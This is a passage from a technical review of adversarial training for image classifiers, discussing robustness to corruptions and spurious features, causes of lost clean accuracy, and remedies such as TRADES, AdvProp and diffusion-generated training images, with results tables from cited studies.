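| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Impulse noise | 51.5% | 75.1% | 79.7% | 75.0% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Motion blur | 79.1% | 82.3% | 80.0% | 75.3% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
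| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Low contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

A radius of 0.1 was best on average, although larger radii did better on some kinds of noise and blur. At large radii, the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the gain. Kireev and colleagues chose the radius using the same corruptions they tested on, which could have inflated the result, but they arrived at the same l_2 radius when they used four other corruptions.

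The Gaussian noise in this benchmark has an average l_2 length of 2.2 to 5.3, so training with a radius of 0.1 protects against noise many times longer than the training perturbations. A linear classifier illustrates how this can happen. The worst perturbation of length 0.1 moves its score by 0.1‖w‖_2, while random noise of length L typically moves it by only L‖w‖_2/√n, where n is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR image, the two shifts are equal when L is about 5.5. Training against short worst-case perturbations can therefore protect a network against much longer random noise, without protecting it against attacks of nearly that length.

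Training directly on Gaussian noise had a different weakness because the network adapted to one noise level. When every training image had noise of standard deviation 0.05, the loss was lowest near that level and higher at both weaker and stronger ones. Adversarial training did not have this problem. Kireev and colleagues point out that it controls the loss throughout the ball, whereas noise of a fixed strength nearly always has the same length. Adding noise to only half of the images reduced the problem and raised average accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%, compared with 83.4% for adversarial training. However, the benchmark includes Gaussian noise, which gives this method an advantage.

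Accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images, however, fell even at a radius of 0.01, to 86.7% and 72.3% respectively. Both corruptions change an image gradually over large areas, and adversarial training leaves networks relatively sensitive to such low-frequency changes. Fog and low contrast also weaken the edges and patterns that identify an object. A network that has learned to ignore faint patterns, because an attacker could have added them, may also ignore real ones that fog has made faint.

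The benefit was much smaller on larger photographs. On a corrupted version of ImageNet-100, the best l_2 radius raised accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. On paintings, sculptures and other renditions of the same classes, accuracy was 33.2% with or without adversarial training.

### Backgrounds and other spurious features

Changes in the source of the images can also break correlations that held during training. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. For example, water is a spurious feature when most photographs of water birds show it. Core features, by contrast, define the class. The l_p ball does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature, and a small perturbation may alter the bird more easily than the background.

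In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) analysed this with linear regression, where adversarial training penalises the dual norm of the weights. As a simplified example, suppose that a core and a spurious feature always have the same value in the training data. The model can then make the same predictions by putting all the weight on either feature or by splitting it between them. If the spurious feature's values are instead three times as large, that feature needs only a third of the weight. The table compares the norms that training on each ball penalises.

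| Weights (core, spurious) | l_infinity ball | l_2 ball | l_1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.33), spurious values three times as large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under an l_2 or l_1 ball, sharing the weight between the two features lowers the penalty because the attacker must divide a fixed budget between them. An l_infinity attacker can change both features by the maximum amount at once, so sharing brings no advantage unless the spurious feature has larger values. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with partly correlated features. When they then disrupted the correlation, models that used all the features lost more accuracy than models that used only the core ones.

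They also tested 20 adversarially trained networks on five image benchmarks. These networks relied more on backgrounds than standard networks did, and the effect was stronger after l_2 than after l_infinity training. Spurious correlations could also improve robust accuracy when they persisted in the test data. A feature can therefore be robust to l_p perturbations and still be spurious, like the blue sky that Santurkar and colleagues' network associated with horses.

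Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which l_infinity perturbations have the opposite effect. Their data have one core feature, which always agrees with the label, and one spurious feature, which agrees with it in a proportion ζ of the training examples. A feature's separability is its squared mean divided by its variance, so a highly separable feature makes the classes easy to tell apart. To keep the analysis tractable, they fitted a linear classifier to clean data, perturbed the data once against that classifier and fitted a second classifier to the perturbed data. They then compared the two on test data in which the spurious feature was uninformative.

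| Training data | Effect of l_infinity perturbations on accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|
| Moderate spurious correlation | rises over a broad range of separabilities |
| Strong correlation, core feature more separable | can rise |
| Strong correlation, spurious feature more separable | can fall |

A rough calculation suggests why. If both features have a variance of 1 and means of size μ_1 and μ_2, the spurious feature points towards the correct class by an average of only (2ζ − 1)μ_2, because it sometimes points the wrong way. An l_infinity attack reduces both averages by the same amount, ε. With μ_1 = μ_2 = 1 and ζ = 0.7, the averages are 1 and 0.4. An ε of 0.1 removes a tenth of the core average but a quarter of the spurious one, which would push the second classifier to rely more on the core feature. With μ_2 = 3 and ζ = 0.95, the spurious average is 2.7, and the core feature loses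 proportionally more. An l_2 attack concentrates on the feature with the larger weight, and in the theory, training on it brought no comparable improvement.

Wang and colleagues obtained similar results when they recomputed the perturbations at every training step, but only with linear classifiers and two-dimensional artificial data. They note that separability is hard to measure in real images. The networks in Moayeri and colleagues' tests relied more on backgrounds even after l_infinity training, as one would expect if backgrounds in those datasets correlate strongly with the label and are easier to learn than the objects.

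## How much clean accuracy is lost, and why

At the usual l_infinity radius of 8/255, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight percentage points. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, report 95.2% after standard training and 87.3% after PGD training of the same architecture. The loss varies widely between datasets, and in some settings it disappears. More data could remove the loss if it comes from a shortage of training images, but not if accuracy and robustness conflict in the data itself.

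### The loss across published models

Bunzel compared the 186 robust models in VanillaBench with several kinds of undefended model. The table gives the mean loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset and ball | Against the best undefended model | Against the median one | Against the same or a similar architecture | Against exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity, 8/255 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
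| CIFAR-10, l_2, 0.5 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l_infinity, 8/255 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, l_infinity, 4/255 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The best undefended models reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 96.1% on CIFAR-100 and 91.0% on ImageNet. Some of them use newer architectures or were trained on very large extra image datasets, so the first column includes differences unrelated to adversarial training. Comparing models with the same architecture is a fairer way to measure how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training. The best undefended model is the better reference for someone deciding whether to deploy a robust classifier at all, who could choose any undefended model instead.

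Of the 184 robust models matched to a standard model, 94 have only an approximate match. For example, Bunzel compares a robust WideResNet-70-16 with a smaller standard WideResNet-40-8, which probably makes the accuracy loss look too small. About a quarter of the robust l_infinity models for the CIFAR datasets also used extra training data, which has the same effect.

An apparent mistake inflates the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100. The most robust model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its match. The match would then have an accuracy of 95.34%, exactly what Bunzel reports for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the comparable WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%. The 14.0-point loss from the ten exact matches is therefore a safer estimate than 17.5. Some figure captions are also wrong. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10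 model, but the mean in the tables is 87.5%.

More robust models do not necessarily lose more clean accuracy. The ten CIFAR-10 models most robust to l_infinity perturbations average 93.7% clean accuracy, six points above the mean for all 98 models. But they also differ from the others in size, training data and method. For a fixed network and dataset, training with a larger perturbation radius usually lowers clean accuracy, as in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments.

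### When there is no loss

On MNIST, adversarial training can preserve clean accuracy. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained a small network with a perturbation radius of 0.1 and measured 99.3% clean accuracy, compared with 99.2% after standard training.

Adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training images are scarce, as it did in Tsipras and colleagues' experiments with smaller training sets. They suggest that requiring the same label throughout the l_p ball around each training image adds information that a small training set lacks, provided that a good classifier for the task should be insensitive to perturbations of that size. This invariance may matter less for photographs than for digits.

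Adversarial training does not always help when data are scarce. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) examines attacks that blur an image or change its lighting. It reports that with only 20 or 50 training images of birds, stronger adversarial training increased even the error under attack. With more images, adversarial training helped.

Clean accuracy can also rise on a large dataset if the network processes clean and perturbed images slightly differently. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, blamed part of the loss on batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations using their mean and variance over the current batch. Perturbed images have different activation statistics from clean ones, so a mixed batch gives values that suit neither. Their method, AdvProp, works as follows:

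1. Attack a batch of clean images, using a second set of normalisation layers.
2. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main normalisation layers and the loss on the perturbed images with the second set.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights, which both kinds of image share apart from the normalisation layers.
4. After training, discard the second set and classify with the main layers.

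On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gain was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 for larger ones. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports a gain of 0.8 points for a ResNet-50. But training only on perturbed images lowered the accuracy of EfficientNet-B3 from 81.7% to 78.2%. When Xie and colleagues switched such a network to clean images for the last part of training, its accuracy recovered to 81.5%.

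A network can therefore learn something useful about clean images from perturbed ones. But Xie and colleagues were aiming for clean accuracy, not robustness, so AdvProp does not show that a robust network can avoid losing clean accuracy.

### A conflict in the data

If the most accurate evidence in the data is vulnerable to small perturbations, as in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust, however many training examples it has. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for models that learn a classification task from labelled examples in their input. In that setting, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even with infinitely many training tasks and infinitely many examples per task.

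Real images contain fragile evidence, such as the high-frequency patterns from which Yin and colleagues' network recognised half of the ImageNet photographs. But robustness and accuracy conflict only if the fragile patterns also carry information about the label that no robust feature supplies.

Raghunathan and colleagues treat human vision as evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but this argument is weaker for benchmarks on which networks outperform people.

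Even where robustness and accuracy conflict, a sufficiently flexible classifier may lose little accuracy at a small radius ε. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied two-class problems in which the classifier can take any shape. They measured the Hausdorff distance between the robust classifier and the most accurate one, which is the greatest distance from a point of one set to the nearest point of the other. This distance is at most proportional to ε or √ε, depending on how regular the most accurate classifier is. Halving ε halves the bound in the first case and lowers it by 29% in the second. The bound does not directly give the accuracy loss in percentage points, because moving the decision boundary causes few errors if few images lie near it.

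### Too few training images

Robustness can require far more training data than clean accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two normally distributed classes with means θ and −θ. The length of θ is √d, where d is the number of input values, and each value has standard deviation σ. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, +1 or −1, and averages the results to get the weights w of a linear classifier.

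Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. With a single training example, w is θ plus a large amount of noise, but the effects of this noise mostly cancel on clean inputs. The margin has a mean of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,550, so clean accuracy exceeds 99.9%.

An l_infinity attack instead lowers the margin by ε‖w‖_1, and in this sum the noise does not cancel. With ε = 0.25, the attack removes the whole margin of a typical input. More training examples average out the noise in w:

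| Training examples | Average clean margin | Reduction by the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,200 | about 47% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 7,300 | about 93% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5,400 | over 99.9% |

The noise in w shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to the fourth root of d, so the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to ε²√d, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy. They also proved that no other learning method can do much better, since with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust accuracy of any method is about 50%.

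The number of examples needed for robustness depends on the form of the data. If every input value is either +1 or −1, linear classifiers still need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 does not. MNIST images are almost black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images it needed for robustness.

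Learning a robust classifier still takes data when the classes are separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers classes with a gap between them. Any linear boundary within the gap classifies every clean input correctly, but only one withstands the largest perturbations the gap allows. To find it, the learner needs examples near the edges of both classes, and the number needed grows with the dimension.

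Robustness was also harder to generalise than clean accuracy in the experiments. Under attack, Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified its training images correctly, but only 47% of test images. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving with more training images well before robust accuracy did.

However, a shortage of images explains low robust accuracy better than a loss of clean accuracy. In the example above, averaging more inputs improves both kinds of accuracy, and one classifier does well on both. Something else must make clean accuracy lower after adversarial training than after standard training.

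### Correct examples that mislead the learner

Raghunathan and colleagues described such a mechanism. They assumed that a perfectly accurate and robust solution exists and that every additional training example has the correct label. The additional examples can still increase clean error if the learner is overparameterised, meaning that many sets of weights fit its training data perfectly. Their learner uses the set with the smallest l_2 norm.

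In their example, the true rule is y = x_1 + x_3, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. The learned weights are (0, 0, 1), so the third weight is right and the first is wrong.

Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1. The first two weights must sum to 1, and the choice with the smallest norm splits them evenly, giving (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has improved, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. If x_1 and x_2 are independent with mean zero and variances λ_1 and λ_2, the average squared error changes from

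λ_1 to (λ_1 + λ_2) / 4

The added example therefore increases the error whenever λ_2 is more than three times λ_1. With variances of 1 and 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75. If all input directions vary equally, added examples with correct targets never increase the error. They also do not increase it once the training data cover every direction, because then only the true weights fit the data.

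The earlier paper *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) shows the same effect with perturbations. In its example, most inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number. A straight line fits the whole numbers, but a robust solution must give the same output just above and below each one, so it looks like a staircase.

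With 40 training examples, standard training found the line, while adversarial training built steps around the examples and made large errors elsewhere. With 25,000 examples, adversarial training was more accurate than standard training. The training problem is convex, so poor optimisation cannot explain the errors with 40 examples.

When Raghunathan and colleagues made the correct output a constant, adversarial training helped at every sample size. A robust solution was simple in this case, and the perturbations only made the learner less sensitive to noise in the targets. This could explain why MNIST and CIFAR-10 behave differently, if robust classifiers are much simpler for digits than for photographs.

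A recent experiment also suggests that some training perturbations reduce clean accuracy while adding little robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified CIFAR-10 training images that a network classified correctly but could misclassify after an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual radius. Limiting these images' training perturbations to 0.8/255, or removing the perturbations, hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Doing the same for the other images greatly reduced robustness.

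Some of the loss in clean accuracy may therefore bring no gain in robustness. Wang and colleagues attribute this loss to a mismatch between changes in the image and changes in its representation, but the experiment also fits a simpler explanation, that full-strength perturbations of these images force the network to learn an unnecessarily complicated decision boundary.

### Well-separated classes and smooth classifiers

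Yang and colleagues argued that accuracy and robustness do not conflict on common image datasets, because images of different classes are far apart. For each training image, they measured the l_infinity distance to the nearest training image of another class.

| Dataset | Usual radius in their experiments | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
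| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. In every dataset, images of different classes are more than twice the perturbation radius apart, so the balls around them do not overlap.

If all possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r. A perturbation of size r leaves an image at most r from its own class and at least r from every other. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or about 27/255. The classifier's scores are also smooth, since none can change by more than 1/r times the size of the perturbation.

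The construction requires the distance to every possible image of each class, but a learner has only the training images. Separation in a finite dataset is also weak evidence against a conflict between accuracy and robustness. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features and a perturbation radius of 0.06, the closest two examples of opposite classes would typically be more than 4 apart, about 70 times the radius. This is because, among so many features, at least one almost always differs greatly. The data would therefore pass Yang and colleagues' test, even though the problem provably has such a conflict.

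Yang and colleagues suspected that current methods either fail to make networks smooth enough or generalise poorly. They measured sensitivity as the largest change in a network's outputs per unit of l_infinity distance, averaged over the test images. On CIFAR-10 they found:

| Training | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
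| Standard | 426 | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 29 | 94.9% | 80.7% | 21.3% |
| Penalty on local curvature | 95 | 100.0% | 91.4% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial | 26 | 99.8% | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 13 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 48.6% |

Poor generalisation is a better explanation for the loss of clean accuracy than a lack of smoothness. Clean accuracy falls by 16 points between training and test images after adversarial training, but by only 6 after standard training. Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, reduced the gap between training and test accuracy somewhat, as one would expect if overfitting contributes to the loss. A lack of smoothness cannot explain the loss, because the standard network is by far the least smooth and also the most accurate.

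### Too little capacity

A robust classifier may also exist but be too complicated for the network to represent. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) cite theoretical results in which a network needs more weights the less sensitive it is allowed to be to changes in its input.

A network that lacks capacity should have trouble even with its training images, as the smaller of two networks did in Yang and colleagues' MNIST experiments. With the strongest TRADES setting, it reached only 97.5% clean accuracy on both training and test images, compared with 99.2% on test images after standard training. The larger network lost no clean accuracy, scoring 99.6% after TRADES and 99.5% after standard training.

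Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks usually do not have this problem. Raghunathan and colleagues describe one that classified all its training images correctly, with and without an attack, and conclude that it had enough capacity. This is good evidence that the network could represent the training labels, but it might have memorised hard images whose robust features it could not represent, so a larger network could still help.

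### What would tell the explanations apart

The most informative experiment would increase the amount of labelled data while keeping the radius fixed, then repeat the comparison with larger networks. The explanations lead to different results:

| Cause of the loss | Unlimited data, same network | Unlimited data, much larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in the data | remains | remains |
| Too few images or misleading examples | disappears | disappears |
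| Too little capacity | remains | disappears |

To test whether clean accuracy falls because there are too few images or because the examples are misleading, researchers could keep the labelled images fixed and change which solution training tends to find. If clean accuracy recovered without a loss of robustness, the labelled images must already have contained enough information.

Experiments with subsets of the training data have given conflicting results on whether more data reduces the loss of clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added images, and they expect it to vanish with enough data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training compared less favourably with standard training as the dataset grew. On MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues saw no loss even with the full dataset, and they attribute the difference from Tsipras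 and colleagues' result to a better starting point for training. The conflict over CIFAR-10 remains, and both groups had to extrapolate because the dataset has only 50,000 training images.

Extrapolating the effect of more training data on clean accuracy is risky because the trend can reverse. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) analyses adversarial training of a linear classifier on two normally distributed classes. With a weak attacker, more data improved clean accuracy. With a medium-strength attacker, more data reduced it over an intermediate range of dataset sizes, and with a strong attacker, more data reduced it almost from the start.

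A shortage of training images probably accounts for a substantial part of the loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels supplied by a standard network, the loss fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. Clean accuracy with the added images was 96.4% after standard training and 91.8% after adversarial training. The remaining loss could come from errors in the supplied labels, limited capacity, a conflict in the data or a need for still more images.

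## What reduces the loss of clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10, training on more images has raised both clean and robust accuracy, whereas new training losses have mostly raised robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy. The largest gains came from artificial images. A generator trained on the original 50,000 photographs can produce almost any number of them. With these images, adversarially trained convolutional networks reach about 93% clean accuracy, compared with about 95% for standard training on the original photographs.

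### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into the two parts that Tanner and colleagues later calculated for linear classifiers:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error covers the images that the classifier gets wrong only because of the perturbation.

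The classifier with the lowest clean error can have the highest boundary error. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches between negative and positive at every multiple of ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no clean errors, but every input lies within ε of a switch, so an attacker can always fool it. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

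Training cannot minimise these errors directly, because a count of mistakes gives no useful gradient. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues derived from the split, replaces each error with a loss that does:

L(f(x), y) + β · max_(‖δ‖_p ≤ ε) L(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities for the image x, and L is the cross-entropy. The first term trains the network to classify clean images correctly, and the second is a penalty that grows when a perturbation changes the network's output. PGD searches for the perturbation that changes the output most. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the gradient of the penalty is zero at the image itself.

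Unlike the loss in plain adversarial training, the penalty doesn't use the label. It pushes the decision boundary away from an image whether or not the network classifies that image correctly. When the network misclassifies an image, the penalty makes the wrong answer more stable, and only the clean term pushes the network toward the right one.

The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a radius of about 8/255, and for a small network on MNIST, with a radius of 0.1. They measured robust accuracy with PGD.

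| β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

As β grows, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, increasing β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 6.0. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the whole range.

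On a larger CIFAR-10 network, TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for plain PGD training. With β = 6, clean accuracy fell to 84.92% and robust accuracy rose to 56.61%. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping removes much of TRADES's advantage over plain PGD training. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) also cites 2020 experiments by Gowal and colleagues in which plain adversarial training offered comparable trade-offs when the training radius varied. TRADES is therefore mainly a convenient way to choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy.

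### Smoother changes towards the boundary

Many later losses focus on hard examples, the perturbed images that still fool the network late in training. The assumption is that the network has not yet learned to treat these images like their clean originals. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, tested this assumption with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by measuring how far perturbations moved the network's class scores. After standard training, perturbations that fooled the network moved the scores further than those that did not, but after adversarial training they moved the scores less.

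Wang and Liu conclude that networks learn these failure cases too well during adversarial training. In their view, the network learns to treat the perturbation as noise, which leaves no useful gradient for improving the decision boundary.

A simpler explanation for the small score changes among the failures may be that these images were close to the boundary from the start. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 point for one image and by 6 for another, and an attack cuts these leads by 2 and 4. The attack fools the network only on the first image, although it changed that image's scores less. This explanation agrees with Wang and Liu's view that the boundary is badly placed for these images, but not necessarily with their view of the cause.

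Their remedy, Robust Perception training, encourages the scores to change at a steady rate between the clean image x and the perturbed image x′. Let z(x) be the list of class scores and m the image halfway between the two. The method adds a penalty proportional to

‖z(m) − (z(x) + z(x′))/2‖²

The penalty is zero if the scores halfway between the clean and adversarial examples equal the average of the scores at those two examples. Like GradAlign, a remedy for catastrophic overfitting, it favours local linearity, but only along the line between the two examples.

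The benefits are small and depend on the method to which the penalty is added. The table shows clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. Consistency training, in the last row, encourages similar predictions on adversarial examples made from different augmentations of the same image.

| Base method | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust, before | Robust, after |
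|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92% | 83.20% | 46.74% | 48.00% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 80.02% | 47.62% | 47.47% |
| MART | 77.93% | 75.44% | 46.70% | 47.03% |
| Consistency training | 83.42% | 84.12% | 47.72% | 48.98% |

The largest gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 came when Wang and Liu added the penalty to ReBAT, a stronger method, on a WideResNet-34-10. Clean accuracy rose from 85.25% to 86.76% and robust accuracy from 54.78% to 54.97%. Clean accuracy was still more than eight points below the 95% that standard training usually reaches.

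### Telling the network the radius

Hou and Liu's model, the Threat Conditional Network, takes the attack radius as an extra input. During training, the radius of each perturbation is chosen at random from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. A small network turns the radius into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's activations, so one set of weights can behave differently for clean and attacked images. AdvProp uses separate normalisation layers for a similar purpose.

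In one setting, a WideResNet-28-10 was given a radius of 0 with every clean test image and 8/255 with every attacked one. It reached 94.19% clean accuracy and 48.27% robust accuracy at 8/255 under 20-step PGD, compared with 86.40% and 45.09% for plain adversarial training of the same architecture. The loss of clean accuracy seems to have almost vanished under these conditions, but in practice nobody could supply the right radius without first knowing which images an attacker had altered. Results for the smaller ResNet-18 show how much accuracy depends on this information.

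| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% |
| Plain adversarial training, random radii | 87.59% | 39.21% |
| Conditional network, input always 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% |
| Conditional network, input always 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% |
| Conditional network, input equal to the true radius | 93.85% | 45.16% |

The fairest comparison in the table is the one with the input fixed at 8/255. There, the network still beats plain adversarial training at that radius by 3.4 points of clean accuracy and 2.1 points of accuracy under PGD.

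The AutoAttack results make the remaining gain doubtful. At 8/255, the ResNet-18 version scored 25.28% even with the true radius as input, compared with 31.29% for plain adversarial training. A WideResNet-28-10 version with 94.56% clean accuracy scored 24.47%, compared with 37.51%. The model did better under AutoAttack only at the smallest radius, 1/255, although Hou and Liu write that it matches or surpasses the best plain network at every radius and under every attack. The plain networks also scored 8 to 12 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, an unusually large drop, so the evaluation may have had other problems.

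### More images, real and generated

If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy partly because training images are scarce, adding images should recover some of the lost accuracy. The added images don't need human labels, because a standard network can label them, as in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiment. Zhang and colleagues point out that the penalty in TRADES can also use unlabeled images, because it only compares the network's outputs with one another.

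For many tasks, no suitable collection of extra images exists. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, made their own with a diffusion model. For CIFAR-10, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model on the dataset's own training images, so that it can generate pictures of a requested class.
2. Generate five million pictures and keep the fifth of each class that a standard classifier rates highest. For larger sets, keep every picture.
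3. Fill each training batch with 20–30% original images and 70–80% generated ones, and use the requested class as the label.
4. Train with the TRADES loss and β = 5.

Earlier work used an older diffusion model in a similar way. The table compares WideResNets under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the two numbers in each network's name give its depth and width. The rows with an older diffusion model or no generated images come from previous work.

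| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million, older model | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million, newer model | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million, newer model | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million, newer model | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 5 million, newer model | 92.58% | 67.92% |
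| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million, newer model | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Training on one million images from the newer model gave the same robustness as training on a hundred million from the older one, with clean accuracy 3.6 points higher. The newer model has a better Fréchet Inception Distance (1.97 against 3.17), but people cannot see a difference in quality between the two sets. Better labels may account for part of the gain, because the older model could not generate images of a requested class and researchers had to label them afterwards.

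The gains also depend on longer training. The largest network trained for 2,000 epochs with generated images and 200 without them. Long runs normally cause robust overfitting, but Wang and colleagues report that the generated images eliminated it.

The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, yet using its images raised clean accuracy by 8 points and robust accuracy by 13.6. The task and the perturbation radius stayed the same, so a conflict in the data cannot explain the part of the loss that disappeared. The original images must have contained most of the necessary information, which ordinary adversarial training did not extract. The generator's design also adds some information, in the form of assumptions about how images vary.

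The benefit of generated images varies between datasets. On CIFAR-100, with 50 million generated images, clean accuracy rose from 60.86% to 75.22% and robust accuracy from 30.03% to 42.67%. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, one million images from a generator trained only on the subset raised clean accuracy just from 51.56% to 53.62% and robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. With a generator trained on all of ImageNet, clean accuracy reached 65.19% and robust accuracy 31.30%, but that generator had learned from many real photographs outside the subset, so using it amounts to using extra data.

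### Learning from the generator's representations

A diffusion model also computes internal representations as it removes noise from an image. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, found that a simple classifier on top of these representations resisted small perturbations better than a standard network did, though it was far less robust than an adversarially trained one. They therefore used the representations as a guide during adversarial training:

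1. Attack the training image as usual and record the classifier's representation of the perturbed version.
2. Add a little noise to the clean image and record the frozen diffusion model's representation of it.
3. Pass the classifier's representation through a small extra network, which translates it into the diffusion model's space.
4. Subtract 1.2 times the cosine similarity of the two representations from the training loss.

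The classifier thus learns a representation of a perturbed image that preserves the information the diffusion model extracted from the clean one. After training, it works without the diffusion model, so classifying an image takes no more computation than before.

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results, again under AutoAttack at 8/255. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer with patches of 2 × 2 pixels.

| Network and generated images | Clean, without guidance | Clean, with guidance | Robust, without guidance | Robust, with guidance |
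|---|---|---|---|---|
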